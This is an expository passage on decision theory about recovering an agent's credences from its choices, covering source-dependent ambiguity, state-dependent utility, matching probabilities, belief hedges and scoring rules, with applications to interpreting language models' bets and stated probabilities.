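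These comparisons make sense only if the middle event's outcome is neither the best nor the worst possible. If $E_3$ were impossible, for example, $E_2$ would have the worst outcome. Baillon and colleagues therefore apply the definition within an "insensitivity region" that excludes the extremes. They consider boundaries at matching known chances of 0.05 and 0.95 good enough for most applications.

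### Comparing a source with itself

Under the assumptions above, the central theorem gives two conditions that are together necessary and sufficient for a source to have a probability. The source must be equally preferred to itself and equally insensitive to itself, with a large enough insensitivity region. There must also be no infinite sequence of disjoint, possible events that the agent finds equally likely.

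A source can be compared with itself because an agent may find some of its events more ambiguous than others. A source is equally preferred to itself if, whenever the agent likes a bet on $E$ at least as much as a bet on $F$, it likes a bet against $E$ no more than a bet against $F$. The usual choices on the three-colour urn violate this condition, because people prefer betting on red to betting on black and also prefer betting against red to betting against black. The second agent, whose weights fit no probability, violates it in the same way with A and B.

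Bets against events take us only part of the way to additivity. We also need to know that if $E$ is at least as likely as $F$, then "$E$ or $G$" is at least as likely as "$F$ or $G$", for any $G$ disjoint from both. The proof divides the source in two ways:

| | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| First division | $F$ | neither $F$ nor $G$ | $G$ |
| Second division | $E$ | neither $E$ nor $G$ | $G$ |

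Because the worst event is the same in both divisions and $E$ is at least as likely as $F$, equal insensitivity implies that a bet on "neither $F$ nor $G$" is at least as good as a bet on "neither $E$ nor $G$". By equal preference, the order reverses when we bet against these events, so "$E$ or $G$" is at least as likely as "$F$ or $G$". Events too unlikely for the insensitivity region need an extra step. Because the source is assumed to be rich, an additive ordering yields a probability, and the assumed dominance condition extends it from bets to all acts on the source.

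Baillon and colleagues interpret probabilistic sophistication within a source to mean that the agent finds the source equally ambiguous throughout. The theorem is convenient for an observer because both comparisons need only bets with two prizes.

### Matching probabilities across sources

Let $p$ be the probability of an event in U. What probability would an event in K need for the agent to find the two bets equally good? Setting the weights equal gives $w_U(p)=w_K(\varphi(p))$, so

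$$\varphi(p)=w_K^{-1}\big(w_U(p)\big).$$

Baillon and colleagues call $\varphi$ a pmatcher. If K consists of known chances, $\varphi(p)$ is the event's matching probability.

The example agent uses known chances unchanged, so $\varphi(p)=0.1+0.6p$ between the steep ends, and its matching probabilities equal its prices. An agent that has the same source function for A, B and C but squares known chances has $\varphi(p)=\sqrt{0.1+0.6p}$.

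| Event | Credence | Price for both agents | Match if the agent takes known chances at face value | Match if it squares them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.63 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.28 | 0.28 | 0.53 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.47 |

The agents pay the same prices, but one would rather bet on a fair coin than on A, while the other prefers A. An observer therefore can't infer an agent's attitude to unknown chances from prices alone.

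The shape of the pmatcher fully describes how two uniform sources differ. The agent prefers K to U exactly when $\varphi(p)+\varphi(1-p)\le 1$ for every $p$. It is more insensitive to U than to K exactly when $\varphi$ is insensitive, meaning too flat in the middle and too steep near the ends. If the sources are equally preferred and the agent is equally insensitive to both, the two source functions are identical and $\varphi(p)=p$. Real pmatchers can be quite flat. From the curves that Baillon and colleagues reproduce for one participant in a stock-index experiment, we can calculate that this person treated probabilities of 0.25, 0.5 and 0.75 like known chances of about 0.27, 0.35 and 0.46.

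Two sources can be compared even if neither has known chances. Suppose the example agent also bets on a second source, weighting an event with credence $p$ at $0.05+0.8p$. A bet on A is then as good as a bet on an event from this source with a credence of 0.4375. The difference between the two credences is 0.0625. Gutierrez and Kemel (2024), in *Measuring natural source dependence*, call this the source premium, the amount of probability the agent will give up to bet on the source it prefers. They warn against comparing each source with known chances and then comparing the results. In one of their examples, two investors have identical source functions for two stocks but weight known chances differently. Measured against known chances, the gap in pessimism between the stocks is 0.2 for one investor and 0.33 for the other, although both would trade one stock for the other on the same terms.

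### Is the recovered measure a belief?

Baillon and colleagues call the measure $P$ for a uniform source "ambiguity-neutral". It gives the probabilities the agent would act on if it treated the source exactly like known chances and its attitude to known chances stayed the same. They suggest thinking of $P$ as the beliefs of the agent's "Bayesian twin".

An agent can lack ambiguity aversion without being neutral. The insensitive agent with the curve $0.2+0.6p$ isn't pessimistic, so if it takes known chances at face value, it has no preference between them and this source. But it pays 0.32 for a bet on C, even though its credence in C is 0.2. An observer who tested only for ambiguity aversion would find none and would probably mistake 0.32 for the credence.

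The twin's probability $P$ may not be what the agent believes. Baillon and colleagues write that $P$ may be a subjective probability or "merely be a mathematical device without any particular interpretation". The alpha-maxmin version of the example agent shows why this caution is justified. It makes the same choices, so an observer would recover a probability of 0.5 for A from it as well, but its priors give A any probability from 0.30 to 0.70. The recovered 0.5 is the centre of that range, and nothing in the agent's choices shows that it takes the centre more seriously than the rest.

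A model by Craig Fox and Amos Tversky, which Baillon and colleagues contrast with their own, splits up the weights differently. In it, the belief itself is non-additive, and the agent then applies the same curve it uses for known chances. The example agent's belief in B is 0.28 in this model, whereas in source theory it is 0.3 and the agent's attitude lowers it to 0.28. Both models give the same prices. Asking the agent how likely B is may help, but Gutierrez and Kemel point out that stated probabilities may also fail to add up, possibly because they reflect attitudes to ambiguity.

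Calling $P$ a credence therefore requires assuming that the agent has one additive degree of belief per event and that its attitude toward uncertainty acts on that belief. The choices don't test this assumption. If it is true, source theory recovers the agent's degree of belief, but $P$ predicts how the agent will rank bets within the source even if it is false.

### Who decides where a source ends?

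The discussion so far has taken the sources as given. Baillon and colleagues mostly let the researcher choose them, as economists choose which goods to distinguish in consumer theory, but their results on uniform sources also hold when the sources are inferred from the agent's choices. Kopylov also allows either approach. Chew and Sagi prefer to infer the boundaries between sources from the agent's preferences.

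One test of whether two events share a source starts with those events and adds whatever else a source containing both would need, such as complements and unions of disjoint events. Of any two disjoint events in the resulting collection, one must contain a part that is exchangeable with the other. If this fails, the two original events don't share a source. Take an urn with 25 red balls, 25 yellow balls and 50 that are blue or green in an unknown mix. For an agent that prefers known chances, "not green" and "not blue" don't share a source that covers the whole urn, even though swapping blue and green turns one event into the other. Such a source would also have to contain green, blue and "red or yellow". Red or yellow would then have to be exchangeable with green, and the agent won't accept that swap.

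This method can separate sources of uncertainty, but it can't identify what each one is. Both of Ellsberg's urns pass the test as sources with even chances, so, as Chew and Sagi acknowledge, an observer who doesn't know how the urns were filled can't tell from the test which one has the known composition.

Drawing a source's borders too wide leads to wrong numbers. The observer who used ten coin tosses to measure the example agent's credence in A got 40% instead of 50% because they treated the coin and A as one source. But if the borders are too narrow, the test is worthless. When a source contains only an event and its complement, some probability always fits the agent's choices, because the observer can assign more than half to whichever the agent would rather bet on, or half to each if it is indifferent. An observer who may redraw the borders after every failed test can therefore never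 find evidence against an agent having credences. The observer has to set the borders before seeing the choices, or test them on new choices.

This difficulty is serious for an AI system that answers questions about almost anything. Suppose a language model prices a bet that a software patch will pass its tests at 0.40 and a bet on rain at 0.45. If its source function is $0.1+0.6p$ for software and $0.05+0.8p$ for weather, its credence is 0.5 in both cases. An observer who assumed the same source function for both bets would wrongly conclude that the model has a higher credence in rain.

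A model's attitudes toward uncertainty may not divide along the same lines as the mechanisms that generate events. Software and weather are an obvious pair to separate because their mechanisms differ, but the model's attitudes might also change with the language of the question, its wording, or how often the topic came up in training. A list of mechanisms would miss all three.

Many of the questions people ask such a system also have only two answers, which are too few to test whether its bets fit a probability distribution. Questions with numerical answers are more useful because an observer can divide tomorrow's temperature or a program's running time into ever finer intervals and check whether one distribution fits all the bets. To interpret a single bet on whether a patch works, the observer would have to use a source function estimated from other software questions and assume that the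 patch question belongs to the same source.

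## Could a different belief explain the same choices?

Every method so far assumes that a prize is worth the same to the agent no matter which event yields it. Without that assumption, even a complete record of an expected-utility maximiser's choices does not determine its credences.

Take two agents that bet on tomorrow's weather. The first has a credence of 0.5 in rain and values a payoff of $x$ points at $u(x)$ in any weather. The second has a credence of 0.8 in rain, but it values the payoff at $0.625u(x)$ if it rains and $2.5u(x)$ if it stays dry, perhaps because it spends its points on picnics. To the second agent, an act that pays $x$ in rain and $y$ in dry weather is worth

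$$0.8\times0.625\,u(x)+0.2\times2.5\,u(y)=0.5\,u(x)+0.5\,u(y).$$

The first agent gives the act exactly the same value, so the two agents make the same choice between any two acts.

The ten coin tosses don't distinguish the two agents either. A bet on half of the sequences is as likely to pay in rain as in dry weather, so both agents find it as good as a bet on rain. The observer would measure a credence of 0.5 for both.

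Credences other than 0.8 can explain the same choices. Suppose an agent has credences $P$ and a utility $u$ that doesn't depend on the state. Any credences $Q$ that give every possible state nonzero probability fit its choices equally well if the observer multiplies the utility in each state $s$ by $P(s)/Q(s)$, because $Q(s)$ then cancels out of the expected utility.

The resulting error can be large. *Belief identification by proxy* (Tsakas, 2023) describes a woman whose husband is paralysed and may recover. Her utility is linear in money, and she is indifferent about buying an insurance policy that costs \$10,000 and pays \$100,000 if he stays paralysed. If a dollar is worth the same to her either way, she must think he has a 90% chance of recovery. But she values money much more if she can spend it with a healthy husband. If a dollar is worth 81 times as much to her in that case, the same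 indifference means she gives him a 10% chance.

### What the axioms leave open

Savage's axioms rule out some kinds of state-dependent utility. Suppose an agent with a credence of 0.5 in rain values $q$ points at $q^2$ if it rains and at $q$ if it stays dry. It prefers to bet on dry weather when the prize is half a point and on rain when the prize is two points, which violates P4. The picnicker's preferences don't reverse in this way, because it chooses exactly as the first agent does. It therefore satisfies every axiom that the first agent satisfies, including P3, P4 and P4\*.

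P3 and P4 constrain the agent's *preferences* in different states, but they don't imply the stronger claim that its *utility* is the same in different states. Savage's theorem gives a unique probability only because it is restricted to representations with a single utility function for all states. Karni (1996), in *Probabilities and Beliefs*, calls this a tacit convention that the axioms don't imply. Machina and Schmeidler build the same convention into their function $V$, which depends on outcomes and their probabilities but not on the state in which an outcome occurs. Their theorem would therefore assign the picnicker a probability of 0.5 for rain.

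According to *Identification of misreported beliefs* (2021), choices between acts can test whether a representation with state-independent utility exists, but not whether that representation is the agent's actual one.

Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane argued in 1990 that it may be unclear what "state-independent" even means. Their argument uses currencies. *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility* (Baccelli, 2019) gives a two-state version that we can put in dollars and euros. A dollar will buy one euro if an event E happens and half a euro if it doesn't. Someone with linear utility is indifferent between winning a dollar if E happens and winning a dollar if it doesn't.

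- An observer who counts in dollars, and assumes that a dollar is worth the same in both states, infers a credence of 1/2 in E.
- An observer who counts in euros sees the same person as indifferent between one euro if E happens and half a euro if it doesn't. If a euro is worth the same in both states, then $P(E)=\tfrac12(1-P(E))$, so the credence is 1/3.

Both observers use a utility function that doesn't depend on the state, and both can explain every choice. They disagree about which currency keeps its value, and no choice between acts can settle that.

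Savage wrote to the economist Robert Aumann that the problem was serious, but added, "I am willing to live with it until something better comes along". This is reasonable for some purposes. Tsakas points out that an observer who only wants to predict the wife's insurance choices can safely assume state-independent utility, since all the representations make the same predictions about those choices. The assumption matters if the observer wants to know what she believes, or whether she will book a holiday for next summer.

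### Do other decision rules have the same problem?

The decision theorist Robert Nau thought that a different belief could explain the same choices under several theories, including Choquet utility, maxmin and probabilistic sophistication. Baccelli disagrees, because most rules other than expected utility weight the states differently for different acts, which makes it harder to attribute a different belief to the agent.

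Suppose a maxmin agent's priors give rain a probability from 0.4 to 0.6. The agent gives rain a weight of 0.4 when an act pays more in rain, and 0.6 when it pays more in dry weather. An observer could get the same two weights from a range of 0.5 to 0.75 by multiplying the value of prizes in rain by 0.8. But the probabilities of dry weather would then be 0.5 and 0.25, and these have to produce weights of 0.6 and 0.4. The first requires multiplying the value of prizes in dry weather by 1.2 and the second requires multiplying it by 1.6, so no single multiplier produces both weights.

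Baccelli proves that every such reinterpretation fails if the agent uses as many linearly independent lists of state weights (none is a weighted sum of the others) as there are states. The maxmin agent meets this condition because it uses two such lists for two states. The example agent's rank-dependent weights for A, B and C also meet it.

So departing from expected utility makes an agent's choices easier to interpret in this one respect. The proof assumes that a prize's value may depend on the state but not also on what the act yields in other states, an assumption Baccelli considers comparable to the one it replaces. The proof also establishes only the agent's set of priors or weighting function. Baccelli accepts that these may mix belief with aversion to uncertainty, so the observer still has to separate the two.

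### Repairs that use more than choices between acts

For an expected-utility maximiser, the observer needs other evidence of what prizes are worth in each state. Karni and Schmeidler (1980), in *An Expected Utility Theory for State-Dependent Preferences*, add a second set of preferences, over lotteries that specify the chance of each state as well as the prizes. Their example is a football fan who can watch a game in an open stadium or on television. Before seeing the forecast, the fan may know which they would choose if it gave a 15% chance of rain. Because the chance of rain is given, this hypothetical choice depends only on how much the fan values each outcome in each kind of weather. A consistency axiom then requires the fan's actual choices to reflect the same values.

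This would reveal the picnicker's credence. Suppose its utility $u$ is linear. If asked to assume a 50% chance of rain, it would be indifferent between 10 points in dry weather and 40 points in rain, so a point is worth four times as much to the picnicker in dry weather. In its actual bets, it is indifferent between 10 points in dry weather and 10 points in rain. If $p$ is its credence in rain, then $p\times1=(1-p)\times4$, so $p=0.8$.

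The method needs comparisons that nobody actually faces, such as sitting in the stadium in the rain versus watching at home while the sun shines. Karni and Schmeidler admit that it is hard to imagine an actual situation with such a choice, though they find the comparison conceivable. *On the Representation of Beliefs by Probabilities* (Karni, 2003) also relies on introspective preferences over hypothetical lotteries. This seems a reasonable way to get an answer, but the observer must then trust what the agent reports about imaginary choices and no longer works from choices alone.

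Karni also proposed eliciting beliefs with very large payments. According to Tsakas, this method assumes that the utilities in each state are bounded, and the elicited belief approaches the agent's actual belief only as the payments grow without limit. An experimenter would need either an enormous budget or hypothetical money.

The economist Jacques Drèze suggested in 1961 that the observer watch agents that can influence which state occurs. Karni and Schmeidler give the example of a traveller who cancels a flight in bad weather and goes by land. This choice changes the probability of an early death, so it reveals something about how much dying early matters to the traveller, which no bet on the flight's safety would show. But the method only works for events the agent can affect, which rules out events like rain tomorrow.

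Tsakas's own method uses ordinary bets on a proxy, a second event related to the first. Suppose the paralysed man has been in a drug trial, with an even chance of getting the drug or a placebo. His wife cares whether he recovers, but once she knows that, she doesn't care which pill he took. The observer offers her bets on whether he got the drug that count only if he recovers. His health is the same whichever prize she gets, so the value of money in that state cancels out. The observer then offers her the same bets, but they count only if he stays paralysed.

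1. The bets show a credence of 0.8 that he took the drug if he recovers, and 0.4 that he took it if he doesn't.
2. She knows that the overall chance of the drug is 0.5. Her probability $r$ of recovery must therefore satisfy $0.8r+0.4(1-r)=0.5$, which gives $r=0.25$.
3. One fifth of that 0.25 goes with the placebo, so her probability that he took the placebo and recovers is 0.05.
4. The placebo has a probability of 0.5, so her credence in recovery given the placebo is $0.05/0.5=0.1$. This is what she would believe if there were no trial, because she thinks the placebo does nothing.

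The method still depends on assumptions that the observer can't verify from the wife's choices. She might worry about side effects, for instance, and then she would care which pill her husband took. But the observer can look for a proxy for which the assumptions are plausible, which is much better than having to assume that she is indifferent to his health.

### Choosing as if

Even if we knew that utility didn't depend on the state, a representation theorem would only tell us that the agent chooses *as if* it had certain credences. The philosopher Lyle Zynda pointed out in 2000 that the same choices also fit beliefs that aren't probabilities. Let an agent's degree of belief in E be $b(E)=9P(E)+1$, so that beliefs run from 1 to 10, and let it maximise

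$$\sum_j\big[b(E_j)\,u(x_j)-u(x_j)\big].$$

The value this rule gives an option is nine times the option's expected utility, so the agent's choices stay the same. But if $P$ gives rain a probability of 0.5, the agent's degrees of belief in rain and dry weather are 5.5 each. They add up to 11, although its degree of belief in the certain event is 10. Why should we say that this agent has additive credences?

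The obvious reason to prefer probabilities and expected utility is that they are simpler. One could also argue that the two scales differ only as Celsius and Fahrenheit do, but then ratios between credences may not be meaningful, just as 99°F isn't three times as hot as 33°F. The philosopher Edward Elliott uses this comparison in *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* to ask whether a credence of 0.99 is really three times a credence of 0.33. On Zynda's scale, the two become 9.91 and 3.97, so the first is only about 2.5 times the second.

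Simplicity is much less help with state-dependent utility. The observer who counts in dollars and the one who counts in euros have equally simple hypotheses. The simplest hypothesis about the wife is that she gives her husband a 90% chance of recovery, but anyone who knew her would have reason to doubt it.

Lina Eriksson and Alan Hájek objected in 2007 to defining credences by preferences. Their counterexample was again someone who has credences but no preferences between outcomes, this time a Zen monk. They concluded that we should take degree of belief as a primitive concept. Neth argues that the monk is a counterexample to constructivism, the view that having a credence just is having certain preferences. Realists hold that preferences only measure credences, so for them the monk is someone whose credences we can't measure.

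Meacham and Weisberg go further in *Rejecting Representationalism*, arguing that representation theorems can neither explain what degrees of belief are nor justify the rule that they should be probabilities. They published the argument in 2011 as *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*. Among other things, they challenge the assumption that the probability a theorem constructs from an agent's preferences matches the agent's actual degrees of belief. Easwaran (2014), in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*, agrees that the theorems give no indication that the two must match.

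The objection seems right about what the theorems prove. An observer can accept it and still treat choices as evidence, but then needs a reason to think that the constructed probability is a belief.

Smolin and Wilder quote a version of interpretationism by Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman, on which a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. If that is all it takes to have a belief, an agent that chooses as if it had a belief does have it. But an interpretationist still has to deal with the two weather agents. Credences of 0.5 and 0.8 in rain predict every bet equally well, so either there is no fact about which of them the agent has, or the predictions must cover more than bets. They could also cover what the agent says, or what it does when it can influence the event.

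Elliott defends the link between belief and preference in *Betting against the Zen Monk* (2019), but he doesn't reduce one to the other. In *The Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Confidence* he starts with both the agent's preferences between acts and its comparative confidence in events. Savage defined the second relation in terms of the first. Elliott turns that definition into a condition that an agent may or may not meet, namely that it is at least as confident of E as of F exactly when, for every pair of prizes, it weakly prefers betting on E to betting on F. Together with his other conditions, this gives a unique probability that fits both relations.

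The picnicker would fail Elliott's condition, because it is more confident of rain but doesn't prefer to bet on it. So his theorem doesn't recover the picnicker's credence of 0.8. It turns Savage's hidden convention into something an observer could check, given independent evidence of which events the agent is more confident of. James Joyce's earlier theorem of this type, from 1999, places stronger conditions on confidence, enough to determine the probability without using preferences.

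### AI systems with unequal error costs

Training might give an AI system utilities that depend on the state. Suppose it has made a medical screening model treat a missed disease as four times as bad as a false alarm. A model that minimises expected loss then answers "diseased" whenever its credence $p$ in the disease is above 0.2, by the same calculation as for the student at risk of dropping out. An observer who thinks the model treats both errors as equally bad will infer from that answer a credence above 0.5.

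In general, if a miss costs $r$ times as much as a false alarm, the answer depends only on whether

$$r\times\frac{p}{1-p}$$

is greater than 1. Doubling the cost ratio has the same effect on the answer as doubling the odds of disease.

In their prompts, Smolin and Wilder tell models that a miss is 2, 4, 9 or 19 times as bad as a false alarm, which should lead to thresholds of 33%, 20%, 10% and 5%. They estimate the threshold at which each model actually switches. Of the three models they compare in detail, the strongest came closest to the thresholds implied by the prompts.

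To estimate these thresholds, Smolin and Wilder use the probabilities that the model states as a scale for its hidden belief. Their method, like Karni's, therefore uses more than choices. It also means that a threshold can be too low either because the model has an extra aversion to misses that the prompt didn't mention, or because its stated probabilities are lower than the credences it acts on. Smolin and Wilder grant that a sceptic could accept all their results and still deny that the models have beliefs.

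Separating beliefs from utilities can be difficult even when it is possible in theory. Helzner (2026), in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization*, fits a model in which an agent is more likely to choose options with higher expected utility. In simulations with realistic amounts of data, he could recover how closely choices followed expected utility, but different combinations of beliefs and utilities fit the choices about equally well, so the data barely narrowed down either. Adding choices with known chances makes the utilities identifiable in principle, but it shrank the range of plausible values by less than 1%. Helzner then ran the method on choices by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two models from 2024, mainly to show that it works on real data.

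This ambiguity matters little for predicting the screening model's next answer, but it matters a great deal for judging whether the model is honest, because, as Smolin and Wilder note, deception means *knowingly* misleading someone. Say the model answers "diseased" and truthfully states a probability of 30%. An observer who assumed that the model treats false positives and false negatives as equally bad will conclude that it believes disease is more likely than not, and will mistake the stated 30% for a lie.

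## How are probabilities measured from pairwise choices?

Most procedures for measuring probabilities set that problem aside and assume a prize is worth the same whichever event yields it. Giving every bet the same two prizes then removes the effect of utility on comparisons between bets, but not the effect of the agent's attitude to uncertainty. The example agent gives an event with credence $p$ the weight $0.1+0.6p$. Some procedures recover its credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in A, B and C, but others don't.

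### Splitting a range in half

Let A, B and C be ranges of tomorrow's highest temperature: below 18°C, from 18 to 22°C, and above 22°C. The observer first looks for the temperature that splits the possible highs into two ranges that are equally good to bet on.

At 10° the agent would rather bet on a higher temperature, and at 30° it would rather bet on a lower one, so the split lies in between. The observer tries 20°, and the agent prefers "below". At 15° it prefers "above". Each choice halves the remaining interval, so six choices narrow it to about a third of a degree, near 18° for this agent. The observer then splits the lower half in the same way, then the lowest quarter.

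| Step | The agent is indifferent between bets on | Probability of each | Price of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 18° and above 18° | 1/2 | 0.40 |
| 2 | below 15° and 15–18° | 1/4 | 0.25 |
| 3 | below 13° and 13–15° | 1/8 | 0.175 |

Because the source function always rises, two equally good bets from one source must be on equally probable events. The observer doesn't need to know the function's shape or the prices of the bets, and the prices would be misleading because they fall by much less than half at each step.

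The first split gives A a probability of 1/2. To measure C, the observer splits the range above that point. If the next two splits fall at 21° and 24°, the temperature has a 1/4 chance of being above 21° and a 1/8 chance of being above 24°, so C's probability is between 1/8 and 1/4. Two more splits narrow this to between 0.19 and 0.22, which leaves between 0.28 and 0.31 for B.

Abdellaoui and colleagues used this procedure for a stock index and for temperatures. It produces numbers whether or not the agent has a probability, so they added checks. In one, people split the middle half of the range again. Our agent's middle half runs from 15° to 21°, and if its bets fit a probability, it should split that range at 18°, where it made its first split. Another check compares the outermost eighths, here "below 13°" and "above 24°", which should be equally good bets. Baillon (2008), in *Eliciting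 Subjective Probabilities Through Exchangeable Events*, found that the procedure avoids distortions from preferences between sources, but additivity can still fail.

Each split depends on the one before it, so if the agent mistakenly puts the first split at 19°, the error carries over to every later split. An agent that anticipates the chain of questions can also exploit it. Suppose it pretends that the first split belongs at a temperature with 70% of its credence below it. The next question then divides a larger event, and a bet on either half wins with a chance of about 35% instead of 25%. Cerroni, Notaro and Shaw tested for this in *Eliciting and estimating valid subjective probabilities* by comparing people who knew about the chain with people who didn't.

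Abdellaoui, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring Beliefs under Ambiguity*, break the chain by fixing the ranges in advance. They asked people about January temperatures in Rotterdam and New York. One question splits the whole range, a second splits the temperatures below 0°C, and a third splits those above. If $P_0$ is the credence in a temperature below zero, the lower split has $P_0/2$ below it and the upper split has $P_0+(1-P_0)/2$ below it. The credence in a temperature between the two splits is therefore

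$$P_0+\frac{1-P_0}{2}-\frac{P_0}{2}=\frac12,$$

whatever $P_0$ is. So three indifferences give the median and a range that holds half the person's credence. To fill in the rest, the observer has to assume a family of distributions, and Abdellaoui and colleagues chose the beta family because it allows for lopsided beliefs. They also repeated the median question with a prize of €10 instead of €50. A different answer would have shown that the ranking of events depended on the prize, contrary to P4.

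### Matching an event to a known chance

A software patch either works or doesn't, so an observer who wants to know whether the agent expects it to work has no range to split. The observer can instead offer a choice between a bet on the event and a lottery that wins the same prize with a known chance, and vary that chance until the agent is indifferent. That chance is the event's matching probability, $m(E)$, and utility cancels because the prizes are the same. The expected-utility maximiser whose square-root utility led it to price a bet at 0.53 when its credence was 0.6 will match the event to a chance of 0.6. This method assumes that the agent has the same utility function for known chances as for every other source of uncertainty, as *Measuring Ambiguity Attitudes for All (Natural) Events* states.

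Matching also works for Buchak's chooser, because $r$ distorts the credence and the known chance equally. It doesn't work for the example agent, whose matching probabilities equal its prices of 0.40, 0.28 and 0.22. A matching probability is a credence only if the agent treats the event exactly as it would a known chance of the same size.

### Adding bets against the events

The observer can detect the discount by also matching the bets *against* A, B and C. Baillon, Bleichrodt and colleagues (2021) use such sets of events in *Belief hedges* to measure attitudes to ambiguity without knowing the agent's beliefs.

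The name comes from finance, where a hedge combines gambles so that the total payoff is certain. Whatever the temperature, exactly three of the six events A, B, C and their complements occur, so additive credences in them must sum to 3 and average 0.5. The example agent's six matching probabilities average 0.40, so the observer knows that the agent dislikes these bets before knowing how likely it thinks any of the events is.

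Recovering the credences takes one more assumption, that matching probabilities lie on a straight line

$$m(E)=\tau+\sigma P(E)$$

for every event that is neither impossible nor certain. The credences in A, B and C sum to 1, and those in their complements sum to 2. So the three matches against the events add up to $3\tau+2\sigma$, the three matches for them add up to $3\tau+\sigma$, and the difference is the slope $\sigma$. For a single event,

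$$m(E)-m(\text{not }E)=\sigma\,[2P(E)-1],$$

and therefore

$$P(E)=\frac12+\frac{m(E)-m(\text{not }E)}{2\sigma}.$$

For the example agent, the calculation looks like this:

| Event | Price for | Price against | Difference | Recovered probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0 | 0.5 + 0/1.20 = 0.5 |
| B | 0.28 | 0.52 | −0.24 | 0.5 − 0.24/1.20 = 0.3 |
| C | 0.22 | 0.58 | −0.36 | 0.5 − 0.36/1.20 = 0.2 |
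| Sum | 0.90 | 1.50 | | 1 |

The slope is 1.50 − 0.90 = 0.60. Six indifferences are enough to recover all three credences, and the events don't have to be divisible. By contrast, rescaling the three prices for the events gave 0.44, 0.31 and 0.24.

With $n$ events instead of three, the difference between the two sums is $(n-2)\sigma$. Baillon and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which two players each choose one of six effort levels without seeing the other's choice. Both do best if they choose the same high level, but whoever tries harder loses money. Their imaginary player matches "the other player chooses the lowest level" to a chance of 0.50, each of the four middle levels to 0.20 and the highest to 0.30. The matches against these events are 0.45 for the lowest level, 0.70 for each middle level and 0.65 for the highest. The matches for the six levels add up to 1.60 and those against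 them to 3.90, so the slope $\sigma$ is 2.30/4, or about 0.58. The formula gives the lowest level a probability of 0.54, the highest just under 0.20, and each middle level 0.07, which is about a third of its match.

### When the line bends

The inversion can still work when the weighting function is somewhat curved, because it uses only the difference between the prices of bets for and against an event. Suppose an agent has probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 for A, B and C, and weights unknown events by $p^2$. It prices bets on them at 0.25, 0.09 and 0.04, and bets against them at 0.25, 0.49 and 0.64. The inversion gives a slope of 1 and recovers the probabilities exactly, because $p^2-(1-p)^2=2p-1$ is linear in $p$.

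A curve that is flat in the middle and steep at both ends distorts the measured probabilities more. For example, an agent might replace an event's odds with their square root. A credence of 0.2 means odds of one to four, which become one to two, so the agent gives the event a weight of 1/3.

| True credences | Slope | Recovered probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.54 | 0.50, 0.31, 0.19 |
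| 0.85, 0.10, 0.05 | 0.72 | 0.78, 0.15, 0.06 |

The errors are small when the credences are evenly spread but reach seven percentage points when one event is very likely, even though every probability lies within the recommended limits of 0.05 and 0.95.

The formula always makes the recovered probabilities add up to one, so their total is no evidence that the method has worked. A better check is to add the match for each event to the match against it. On a straight line this sum is $2\tau+\sigma$ for every event. The example agent's sums are all 0.80. The agent with the curve $p^2$ has sums of 0.50, 0.58 and 0.68, so the observer can detect the bend even though it causes no error here. The second agent, whose bets fit no probability at all, has sums of 0.90, 0.73 and 0.80, yet the formula still gives it plausible-looking probabilities of 0.42, 0.37 and 0.21.

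The agent that takes square roots of odds passes this check because its sums are always 1. To detect it, the observer has to divide the possibilities in another way and compare the slopes. For this agent, the slope could be 0.54 for one division and 0.72 for another. Baillon and colleagues prove that, when events are finely divisible, the slope and the average match stay the same across all such designs only if the line is straight.

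Regrouping also reveals sources that aren't uniform. Suppose the balls in Ellsberg's three-colour urn are numbered, with 1 to 30 on the red balls. An observer who divides the other balls into odd and even will find no aversion to ambiguity, because every probability is known. If the observer divides them into black and yellow instead, the formula still gives our maxmin agent a probability of 1/3 for each colour, but the agent's sums are 1 for red and only 5/6 each for black and yellow.

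### Asking for a number

Measuring a credence through choices between pairs of bets takes time. Under a scoring rule, the agent instead reports a number and receives a payment that depends on that number and on whether the event occurs, so a single report is a choice among many options. The quadratic rule pays $1-(1-r)^2$ if the event occurs and $1-r^2$ if it doesn't, where $r$ is the report. If the agent maximises expected utility and its utility is linear, its expected payment rises until $r$ reaches its credence and then falls, so its best report is its credence.

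Other agents have reason to report something else. An agent with square-root utility and a credence of 0.8 does best to report about 0.74, because that makes the two possible payments more equal than a report of 0.8 would. In 2009, the economist Theo Offerman and colleagues proposed a correction. The observer first collects reports about events with known chances and plots report against chance. If the agent reports 0.74 for a known chance of 0.8, the observer corrects a report of 0.74 about rain to a probability of 0.8.

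This correction assumes that the agent treats the rain and the known chance alike. The example agent reports known chances truthfully, so the correction leaves its reports for A, B and C unchanged at 0.50, 0.48 and 0.42. When it reports a number below one half for B, it earns less if B happens, so B gets the worse outcome's weight of 1 − 0.52 = 0.48, which becomes the report. The three reported probabilities total 1.40, although the same agent priced the three bets at a total of 0.90.

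Buchak's chooser with $r(p)=p^2$ and linear utility reports exactly one half for every chance between about 0.29 and 0.71, because that report gives the same payoff whatever happens. The observer can't recover the chance from the report within this range, so A and B still look alike after the correction.

According to *Nondistortionary belief elicitation* (2025), it is standard in recent work to pay the score as a chance of winning a fixed prize instead of in money, because this keeps attitudes to risk from influencing the report. The agent only has to prefer a better chance of the prize. Paying this way also solves the problem for Buchak's chooser, if the chooser works out its overall chance of winning before applying $r$. It doesn't help with the example agent, which reports the same three numbers as before.

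In 2009, Edi Karni proposed a mechanism that combines a report with matching. The agent states a number, and the observer draws another at random between 0 and 1. If the drawn number is lower than the stated one, the agent gets the bet on the event. If it is higher, the agent gets a lottery that offers the same prize with a probability equal to the drawn number. Suppose the agent's credence is 0.6 but it states 0.5. If the draw is 0.55, it gets a 55% chance of winning when it would have preferred the bet. If it states too high a number, it can get the bet when it would have preferred the lottery. The best number to state is therefore the one at which it is indifferent between the two.

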